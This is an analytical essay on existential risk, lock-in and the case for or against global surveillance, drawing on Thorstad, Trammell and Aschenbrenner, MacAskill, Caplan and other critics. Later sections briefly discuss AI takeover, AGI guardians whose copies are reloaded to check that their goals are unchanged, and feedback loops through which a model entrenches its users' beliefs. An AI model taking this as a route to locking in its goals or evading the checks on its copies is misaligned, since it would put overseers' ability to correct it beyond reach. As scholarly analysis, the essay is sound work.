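Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might be better off enjoying the time they have.

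Someone who thinks civilisation will always be vulnerable is in a similar position. Preventing one attack leaves people exposed to the next, so it secures few of the vast number of future lives counted in arguments for longtermism. Prevention still matters, because *v* is the value of a century of life for the whole world. But anyone who argues that the far future dominates the calculation has to explain how the risk will fall.

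This helps Bostrom in one respect, because stabilisation is meant to last. Lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent in every century would raise the value of the future from 4*v* to 999*v*. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or any that grow out of them, would last for the millions of years that so large a gain would require.

The model also treats every catastrophe as extinction, whereas the devastation Bostrom describes would leave survivors. If each disaster destroyed only the value of its own century and people always recovered, a 20 per cent risk each century would reduce the future's expected value by a fifth, rather than by nearly all of it. Thorstad's result therefore applies mainly to x-VWH, the existential version of the hypothesis, and to disasters from which civilisation never recovers.

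### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

People who think the present is dangerous usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more patient and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already have more than 5 per cent of the world's people. A world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as the governments of those countries do, and at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. He thinks that increase is far too small.

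This calculation covers only how much a government cares. Political unity could also remove a cause of the danger, since without rival states no government would have another to fear in a nuclear crisis. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) also suspects that we are doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". Settlements on other planets could be such a change if their risks were independent. If five settlements each had a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in a century, the chance of losing all five in that century would be about one in 3,000. The possibility of war between them, or of colonists carrying an engineered disease, would make the real chance higher.

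### The growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. They argue that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

In their simplest model, the risk at any time depends only on how advanced technology is. If *X* is the total of all the yearly risks, the chance of surviving for ever is e<sup>−*X*</sup>. Suppose civilisation must spend fifty years at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and fifty at 2 per cent before its technology makes it safe. Then *X* is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the chance of survival is 22 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, civilisation spends half as long at each stage, *X* falls to 0.75, and the chance rises to 47 per cent. If progress stops at the first stage, the 1 per cent risk continues every year until disaster comes. If no later technology would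 bring safety, disaster is certain however fast progress is.

This does not explain why safety should ever arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and let *x* be the share of this that it actually consumes. The yearly risk is proportional to:

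*A*<sup>*α*</sup>*x*<sup>*β*</sup>

Both exponents are positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. But *β* is larger than *α*. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves *x*, people consume as much as before, while the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼ and so falls by half. A growing society can keep doing this, and the total risk remains finite.

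How much the planner spends on safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Poor people may accept danger in exchange for a little more consumption because they gain a lot from it. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying. If this effect is strong enough, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safe period sooner, and expecting a richer future gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety today.

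Thorstad considers an earlier version of the model one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who worry about engineered diseases or AI blame technology itself. In the later version, technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

One of several assumptions open to doubt is that progress speeds up everywhere at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where dangerous technology accelerates but the tools that offset its dangers do not. For some parameter values, the faster growth raises the total risk from 2, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance of survival, to infinity, which leaves none. This is consistent with Bostrom's case for differential technological development, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that favouring vaccines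 over the tools for making pathogens may do more good than changing the overall speed of research.

Another assumption is that spending can buy safety, which might not hold for a black ball. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a rich society might give up half of its consumption and still find no effective defence to spend the money on. The exponent *β* would then be close to zero for that danger, and wealth would not reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner warned in the original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

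Some black balls would do their damage at the moment of discovery, as in Bostrom's example of a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each experiment carries the same risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, faster progress brings the experiments forward without changing the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from those that remain. Haste could also make each experiment more dangerous. Suppose that the risk in a decade rises with the square of the number of experiments. A hundred experiments at ten per decade would take ten decades and carry 10 × 10<sup>2</sup> = 1,000 units of risk, while at twenty per decade they would take five decades and carry 5 × 20<sup>2</sup> = 2,000.

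In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The business blog 2PM took this to mean that danger has to be "outrun", but its *Strategy* (2026) also quotes a passage from the paper that allows for cases like the squared one, in which growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

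A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that stagnation might be better if the present risk is low and the coming peak is very high. If stopping now would hold the risk at 0.01 per cent a year, while going on means living through a dangerous century whose annual risks add up to 1.5, a stagnant civilisation would take 15,000 years to accumulate the same total. Someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years should then prefer to stop, while someone who hopes for a future of millions of years should prefer to go on, provided that civilisation really would be safe afterwards.

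Of the model's assumptions, the single planner fits Bostrom's world least well. The planner weighs the benefits of consumption against the danger to everyone, then sets policy for the whole world. Nobody can do this in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a post about an early draft, pointed out that states may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their warheads while growing richer. In Bostrom's world, growth could therefore pay for safety only if governments first found a way to act together.

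## Whether early choices persist or wash out

If civilisation survives, today's decisions can shape the far future only if their effects last. Two simple models show how differently early events can matter.

In the first, which the mathematician George Pólya studied, an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. (The balls don't represent inventions, as they do in Bostrom's urn.) Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Early draws affect this value most. If the first ball is red, the expected long-run share of red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If a red ball is drawn when the urn already holds 500 of each colour, the expected share rises only to 50.05 per cent. Adding an extra red ball at the start also raises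 the expected share to 67 per cent, so a person can have a lasting and predictable influence even when nobody can predict the outcome.

In the second model, a society is either tolerant or intolerant. In each period, a tolerant society becomes intolerant with probability *a*, and an intolerant one becomes tolerant with probability *b*. If two societies start in opposite states, the difference between their chances of being tolerant after *t* periods is:

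(1 − *a* − *b*)<sup>*t*</sup>

When *a* and *b* are both 0.05, only 0.5 per cent of the initial difference remains after 50 periods. The society that began tolerant then has a 50.26 per cent chance of being tolerant, compared with 49.74 per cent for the one that began intolerant. A reformer could still do lasting good by lowering *a* to 0.01, which would raise the long-run chance of tolerance to 83 per cent, but only if *a* stayed that low.

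An absorbing state, one that a society can enter but never leave, changes this result. Suppose the society also has a probability *c* in each period of permanently locking in its current state. The share of the initial difference that lasts forever is then *c*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). In the table, *a* and *b* stay at 0.05.

| Chance of lock-in per period | Share that lasts if lock-in is possible from the start | Share that lasts if lock-in becomes possible after 50 periods |
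|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The effects of today's choices may last as long as civilisation does if lock-in is close, but if it is a long way off, they will mostly have faded by the time it happens.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems, even though it is the obvious absorbing state. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were one-half, there would be only a one-in-four chance that our region stayed empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would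 then be worth about 75 per cent less than it appears. Anyone who thinks they would be worse is judging which civilisation would have the better long-run future. So is anyone who fears AI takeover, since the machines would probably build a civilisation of their own.

### The keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of something like Pólya's urn. Typists learn the layout that most offices use, and offices buy the layout that most typists know, so each sale makes the next more likely. The economist Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that this had locked the world into an inferior design. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and David reported US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

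Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and suspected that Dvorak himself had been involved. In a 1956 government trial, typists switching to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than typists who had stayed with QWERTY and received extra training.

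Both sides agree that the keyboard layout has persisted, but they disagree about whether it has made anyone much worse off. Suppose a better layout saves 5 per cent of typing time and takes 100 hours to learn. Someone would have to type for 2,000 hours to recover the time spent learning it, so a casual typist may sensibly never bother. An arrangement can therefore last because switching isn't worth the trouble, and this kind of persistence does little harm. People would have a much stronger reason to abandon an arrangement that did them serious harm.

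### Pogroms and the slave trade

Values may be harder to change than keyboard layouts. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and many towns murdered their Jewish inhabitants. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, asked whether the same towns were more antisemitic almost 600 years later. Of the 325 towns they found with clear medieval records and Jewish communities in both periods, 235 (72 per cent) had carried out pogroms during the plague.

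In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns that had had a medieval pogrom as in towns that had not. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high in the towns with a medieval pogrom, and their inhabitants wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In a summary, Voigtländer and Voth count 20 pogroms in the 1920s, 19 of them in places with a record of medieval violence against Jews. If the medieval record had made no difference, we would expect about 14 of the 20 to be in such places, and a result as lopsided as 19 would occur about 1 per cent of the time.

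Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so the hostility apparently persisted while few Jews lived there. Most of the towns were small and had few newcomers, and customs may have helped sustain it. Deggendorf in Bavaria, for example, celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Yet the great majority of towns with medieval pogroms had none in the 1920s, so a medieval pogrom made a later one more likely but not inevitable. Voigtländer and Voth also found much less persistence in cities with long-distance trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

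In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), the economist Nathan Nunn found that the African countries that had lost the most people for their size tended to be the poorest in 2000. He and Leonard Wantchekon then used a survey of more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries and found that members of heavily raided ethnic groups trusted their neighbours, relatives and local governments less. To test whether these groups had already been distrustful and so more willing to sell people, they used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many of its members slavers took. Distance predicted mistrust in Africa, but they found no such pattern elsewhere.

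Even if both results are right, six centuries is a short time for judging whether early choices persist. If a difference between towns halves every 200 years, an eighth of it remains after 600 years, enough for historians to detect easily. After 10,000 years, less than one part in a thousand trillion remains.

### Whether the correlations are real

Neighbouring places resemble each other, which can create seemingly strong links between the past and the present where none exist. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" score. The two scores were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar values for each. They tested whether one score predicted the other, using a method that ignores this similarity. The method found a significant link in about 38 per cent of the trials, when it should have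 found one in about 5 per cent.

The method goes wrong because it treats every town as independent evidence. In the simulation, 250 towns estimated an average about as precisely as 12 unrelated towns would have. The estimate that 19 pogroms out of 20 would occur by chance only 1 per cent of the time rests on the same assumption, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

Conley and Kelly re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies of historical persistence. Most had originally reported that a link so strong would arise by chance around one time in a thousand or less. After allowing for broad regional trends and for the tendency of neighbouring places to be similar, Conley and Kelly found that only two results passed the usual 5 per cent test and two more passed at 10 per cent. They name the pogrom study and Nunn's work on the slave trade among the notable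 examples of this literature, but stress that they are not disproving individual studies. The past may matter as much as the original researchers thought, or hardly at all, and the available data often cannot show which.

This criticism applies less to Voigtländer and Voth, because they compare towns that are very close together. Reutlingen and Tübingen are no more than 25 kilometres apart but had opposite records during the plague, and a trend across the whole of Germany would not easily explain that difference. But researchers also choose what to study, and they seldom write papers on persistence about something that faded within a generation. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, lists publication bias and "answers in search of questions" among the common objections to the field.

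### Whether abolition was inevitable

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery, a great moral change, might not have happened. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that the British campaign against slavery owed a lot to the particular circumstances after the American Revolution.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams linked abolition to the decline of the West Indian plantations. If the plantations were failing anyway, Britain would probably have given up slavery without a moral campaign. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Even if Drescher is right and economic decline did not force Britain to act, abolition wasn't necessarily a fluke, because literacy, mass politics or religious change might have produced a similar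 movement elsewhere.

Nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, but they did not all do so independently. Britain used its navy and diplomacy to press other states, including Brazil, to end the slave trade. The revolution in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, is better evidence that abolition did not depend on Britain, because enslaved people there won their own freedom from 1791 onwards. Abolition was also sometimes reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802.

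The timing of abolition may have been contingent even if abolition itself was very likely in the long run. If a successful movement had only a 10 per cent chance of arising in each 30-year generation, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be about 97 per cent. A delay of several centuries would have been terrible for the people enslaved, but it might have left little trace after a million years. If some regime could have made slavery permanent in the meantime, however, the timing could have determined whether slavery ever ended.

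### Language models and their users

A newer concern is that AI systems could entrench beliefs by learning them from people and then repeating them back. Suppose that a user tells a chatbot what they think, the developers train the next version on such conversations, and the user takes the new version's agreement as an independent second opinion. The same evidence has now counted twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. It has one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if:

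(*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, and everyone eventually finds the truth. At 0.11 it is 1.21, and each round adds more false confidence than the users' own observations can correct. But the model assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues concede that people may also trust a source less when it pools more opinions. That would keep the left side down as *N* grows.

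They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people, with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit, and an authority that these people consulted and that learned its views from them. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence from the world and were instructed how far to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines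 were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain what caused the drops. The study is better evidence that a feedback loop is possible than that one is under way. Less varied messages do not necessarily reflect false beliefs, and a year of data cannot show that a change is irreversible. If the effect is real, developers could weaken it by changing how they train their models.

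### Greater control over the future

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has changed constantly, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. In Forethought's essay he argues that the main causes of change may soon disappear. People have failed to control the distant future because they die, their children think differently, and no institution reliably carries out its founders' wishes. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, to remove these limits.

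MacAskill's account of institutions comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then put the AGI in charge of robotic police and soldiers. It could store copies in many places in case some were destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what their constitution means. Two rival states could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's machines.

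Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, partly because digital information need not decay. If the institution keeps ten copies of the AGI, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in any year, and replaces damaged copies from good ones, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10<sup>−20</sup>. The chance of this happening at any time in a billion years is about one in a hundred billion. But a war or a bad order could destroy every copy at once, as with Manheim's identical backups. Perfect copying also preserves any mistake in the original, and a constitution may be hard to apply to situations its founders never imagined.

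The other forms of control work on people, or on whatever beings succeed them:

- **Immortality.** Death has always limited how long one person's values can rule. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designing beings.** Most future minds may be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose their children's values too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens who were designed to approve of him. Democracies could also entrench their errors this way. If moral progress happens partly because young people form their own views, it could stop when their elders choose those views for them.
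- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt. A preference can also protect itself, as when someone chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting it.

### Fewer disruptions

Even a ruler who lived forever could lose power to an invention, a natural disaster, a rebellion or an invasion. MacAskill expects inventions to become rarer as people discover most of what there is to discover. He also expects better forecasting to prevent many mistakes and natural disasters. A dominant country or alliance, or in the extreme case a totalitarian world government, would have no foreign rivals to fear.

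Power could also stay divided but stop changing hands. If defence were always much easier than attack, whoever held a territory could keep it indefinitely. Defensive advantages have never lasted in the past, since new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. MacAskill suggests that the distances between stars might make the advantage permanent. The first allocation of star systems could then decide who owned them for as long as civilisation lasted. If they went to whoever reached them first, the allocation would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. He adds that the allocation could come soon after an explosion in AI capabilities, because sending small probes to every reachable galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

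### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could secure power for a million years in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of ruling for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

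Whether a regime can make its early choices persist depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. A regime with a 10 per cent chance of collapse every decade has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance is 10 per cent at each stage, but the first stage lasts a decade and each later one is twice as long as the one before, the regime must survive only 17 stages to last a million years, and it has about a 17 per cent chance of doing so. If the chance of collapse also halves with each stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

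The same process could protect something good. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could extend into longer ones. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already succeeded in making their liberal ideals last, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds those ideals into the institutions that follow.

He also thinks people will want to lock in their values. Holding power helps to protect whatever someone values, and a liberal who declines to entrench liberalism risks fascists winning later. Popes, kings and dictators have tried to eliminate rival beliefs throughout history.

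MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If the future had an equal chance of being wonderful or worthless, with nothing in between, resolving a third of the variance would be like learning something that moved the chance of a wonderful future from 50 per cent to about 79 or 21 per cent. The estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century and produces explosive technological progress.

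### What history can and cannot test

MacAskill's historical examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench their values, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone in England to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia and fell within four years. Pope Innocent III's crusade did help wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, but the Reformation later ended Catholic control of much of Europe. In his review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson agrees with most of *What We Owe the Future* but disagrees with MacAskill about lock-in.

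A sceptic can argue that a regime has to survive every cause of change at once. If cultural drift, foreign competition, rebellion and the rulers' own errors each have a 1 per cent chance per year of ending a regime, it will last about 25 years on average. If technology removes three of the four, the average rises to about 100 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime must keep the combined risk below about seven in ten million per year, and a single overlooked cause would be enough to push the risk above that level.

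The reply is that past regimes lacked the tools that would remove these causes. The table compares each cause with the closest historical precedent for its proposed remedy.

| Cause of change | What might remove it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Immortal rulers, or copies of them | None |
| New generations think differently | Beings designed to hold certain values | Schooling and propaganda, which often fail |
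| Officials disobey or reinterpret the rules | Institutions run by AGI | Written constitutions and religious orders |
| People change their minds | Irreversible self-modification | Vows, which people can break |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Technological maturity | None |
| Foreign rivals invade or compete | Global dominance, or a permanent advantage for defence | Regional empires and castles, none of them permanent |

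There is no direct historical test of immortality or technological maturity, and there are only poor substitutes for designed minds, self-modification and rule by AGI. No state has ever dominated the whole world either. Fallen empires are therefore good evidence that ordinary methods fail, but little evidence about untried ones. For the same reason, MacAskill cannot point to a case where the untried methods worked.

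Researchers can test some parts of the plan to reload the original AI system as a guardian in advance. For example, they could check whether an AI system can tell when a modified copy of itself has acquired different goals. The plan would fail immediately without this ability, and even a guardian that had it would still have to succeed against every later copy, including ones far more capable than itself.

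## Whether protection against catastrophe would itself damage the future

Many of the tools that would protect civilisation from destruction could also make a bad order permanent. For example, an AI system that could keep a constitution in force for a million years could also catch anyone who tried to build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Someone who fears only black balls should therefore want effective policing and strong global governance, but giving any institution that much power should worry someone who fears only that civilisation will settle on the wrong values. Anyone who has both fears must decide how much of one danger to accept in order to reduce the other.

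### How much a safer world could afford to lose

MacAskill's model gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. It multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future after that. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival is 0.80 and a surviving future is worth 0.10, so the expected value is 0.080. Suppose also that a worldwide surveillance system would raise the chance of survival to 0.95, but would make society more conformist and harder to reform, lowering the value of a surviving future to 0.08. The expected value would then be 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076. The system would remove three-quarters of the risk but still make the future slightly worse in expectation. It would break even if a surviving future were worth about 0.084.

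More generally, if a measure raises the chance of survival from *S*<sub>0</sub> to *S*<sub>1</sub>, it is worthwhile only if the share of the future's value that it destroys is below:

1 − *S*<sub>0</sub>/*S*<sub>1</sub>

| Survival without the measure | Survival with it | Largest loss of value worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 47 per cent |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 16 per cent |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 4 per cent |
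| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 per cent |

The formula does not include the value of a surviving future, so people who disagree about how narrow the range of valuable futures is can use the same limits. They may still disagree about how much value a particular system would destroy.

Protection could also damage the future by creating a small chance of permanent tyranny. If such a tyranny would be worth nothing, the system in the second row is worthwhile as long as it makes fewer than 16 per cent of surviving futures tyrannical. If the tyranny would be as bad as an ordinary surviving future is good, the limit is about 8 per cent.

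In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He also argued that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could easily help bring about this greater threat.

Caplan admitted that his figure involved guesswork. It also does not quite fit the calculation, because it is his overall probability, and the probability would presumably be higher in a world that had already built a global government. However, a thousand-year tyranny would take up only a thousandth of the life of a civilisation that lasted a million years. It would be appalling for everyone who lived under it, but it would destroy most of the future's value only if its effects outlasted it.

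Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2005 that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. This is only partly reassuring, because both countries had foreign rivals and mortal rulers, and a future world government might have neither.

### How a protector could become a danger

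In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. He leaves aside the harm to privacy and freedom, which he thinks is obvious. He observes that states have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on the scale Bostrom describes. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

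A state that had to prevent disasters for centuries would have to stay in power. Tabarrok thinks it would therefore crush dissent and block any invention that might create a rival. European landowners had similar reason to fear the new merchants and industrialists. The state would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's imagined system already depends on AI to interpret everyone's recordings, and his global institution might keep some nuclear weapons.

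Tabarrok adds that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels and farming that depletes groundwater, although they could stop. A world government might likewise tolerate a danger that enriched the people who ran it.

Caplan argues that tyranny would make a surviving future less valuable, whereas Tabarrok argues that the state would also kill people, and so would raise the chance of survival by less than its supporters expect. But Tabarrok gives no probabilities, and his historical cases do not show that the chance would fall. If the state removed 15 percentage points of risk and added 5, civilisation would still be more likely to survive.

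Catherine Brewer, another critic, begins with the most favourable case, in which good people run the surveillance system, it works extremely well, the public has agreed to it democratically, and it covers the whole world. Even then, she expects people to think less freely and behave more conventionally because they are being watched. This would matter a great deal if good futures are a narrow target, since moral progress has often begun with unpopular ideas.

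Brewer then drops her assumptions one at a time. If the people in charge are not good, they can use the system to stay in power, or use it against peaceful protests as well as bombs. People who want to cause harm would also have a reason to seek jobs in it. If the system does not cover every country, plotters can work in one it misses. If the public has not agreed to it, people may refuse to cooperate. Brewer doubts that they would agree, because each person would give up a lot for a small personal benefit. Two of her assumptions also conflict, since a system that covered every country would probably have to include some whose citizens had voted against it.

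Brewer's assumption that the system works is especially hard to meet because plotters are so rare. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and that software flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. It would also miss 80 plotters, which might be tolerable if each could only destroy a building, but not if any of them could release a pathogen that would kill billions. Brewer fears that governments would nevertheless trust the system and neglect their other defences. She tentatively concludes that its drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits.

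### Emergencies and the people who declare them

A government may damage a free society unintentionally when it reacts to a frightening threat. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call this the "stomp reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say the country's surveillance network still relies on it. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disasters. This finding is suggestive, but governments that use emergency powers may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons.

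Cremer and Kemp's best example of how governments respond to an existential threat is nuclear weapons. Because a war could begin suddenly, the United States gave one person, the president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. It also kept far more of its military activity secret. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less democratic but not necessarily safer. They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also argue that surveillance is often controlled by the organisations most likely to create new dangers, such as armed forces and large technology companies. This last point is strongest for Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which the powerful are the danger.

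Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about what happens when people treat humanity's survival as a matter of security. They draw on a theory in international relations that calling something a security issue is a political act, because it claims that a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures. A threat is usually direct and close, but a risk is only a possibility of future harm, so governments that treated risks as threats could justify exceptional measures against almost anything.

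Someone would also have to decide what humanity's interests are. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would present its own interests as everyone's. This could damage the future even without a dictator. In the society that owns its digital workers, an agency ordered to protect civilisation might count that ownership as part of what it was protecting, and treat anyone who tried to free the workers as a danger.

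Hobson and Corry raise these possibilities without estimating how likely they are. Refusing to treat a danger as an emergency also has drawbacks. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that nuclear war is an objective threat to humanity's existence and that the present international order has failed to deal with it.

Cremer and Kemp propose more democratic control, with citizens' assemblies deliberating about policies on extreme risks and ordinary voters approving them. They note that democracies prevent famines, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Democratic control could protect people against reckless experts and officials, but it would do less for those who cannot vote. A commenter on Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper, complained that it never mentions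 how hard it is to include future generations in democratic decisions. An assembly whose members were content to own digital workers might also vote to keep owning them.

### Whether Bostrom recommends surveillance

Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". In the online discussion of their paper, a defender of Bostrom replied that this misreads him. Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he describes at length how surveillance could go wrong, for example by helping despots put down rebellions or by making everyone conform for fear of an outraged mob.

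The rejoinder was that Bostrom's private wishes hardly matter, because readers may act on what he published. He chose a policy journal and opened the article with a box of policy implications. The version for general readers ended with a message to anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilisation. Another participant proposed that such work should either carry a clear warning that it is philosophy or examine the history of totalitarian surveillance as carefully as policy advice should.

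The defender is right about what Bostrom wrote. In the box, he writes that civilisation would need worldwide surveillance to deal with inventions of a certain kind, and he offers only a *pro tanto* reason for it. But the rejoinder is about the article's effects, and a conditional recommendation can do harm if the people who act on it forget the condition.

Ćirković sides with Bostrom and thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstood him, because Bostrom's measures would make totalitarianism more likely only in proportion to the size of the threat. This proportionality would be a safeguard if governments judged threats accurately, but a government that wants more power has a reason to exaggerate them.

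Cremer and Kemp also deny that people must choose between surveillance and catastrophe. They argue that the choice seems forced only to someone who, like Bostrom, considers a permanent halt to technological progress a catastrophe in itself. Someone content with a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology could, in their view, stop developing the dangerous kinds. This adds an option, but it would still require enforcement. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the recipe exists before anyone can ban it, and a ban would require much of the policing that Cremer and Kemp hope to avoid.

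### Ćirković's two proposals

Ćirković hopes to reduce the danger before anyone needs a surveillance state by mapping possible technologies and curbing totalitarianism and the radicalisation it causes (the Ye Wenjie effect).

As an example of how mapping might work, he cites researchers who matched forecasting techniques to aerospace technologies using several mathematical criteria, with allowances for imprecise data. Their task was very different from finding a black ball, because aerospace engineers have a century of experience to draw on and the researchers were comparing forecasting methods, not looking for unknown dangers.

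A good map could also be dangerous. It would resemble the published list of pandemic viruses that Esvelt fears, but would cover every field. It would also be hard to keep secret once many people had seen it, as would the recipe for the easy bomb. Mapping therefore seems most useful for accidents (Type-0), since nobody wants a physics experiment to destroy the planet and a warning gives no one a weapon. The early warnings about mirror life are a partial example of this use. For easy weapons (Type-1), it might be safer to map the defences.

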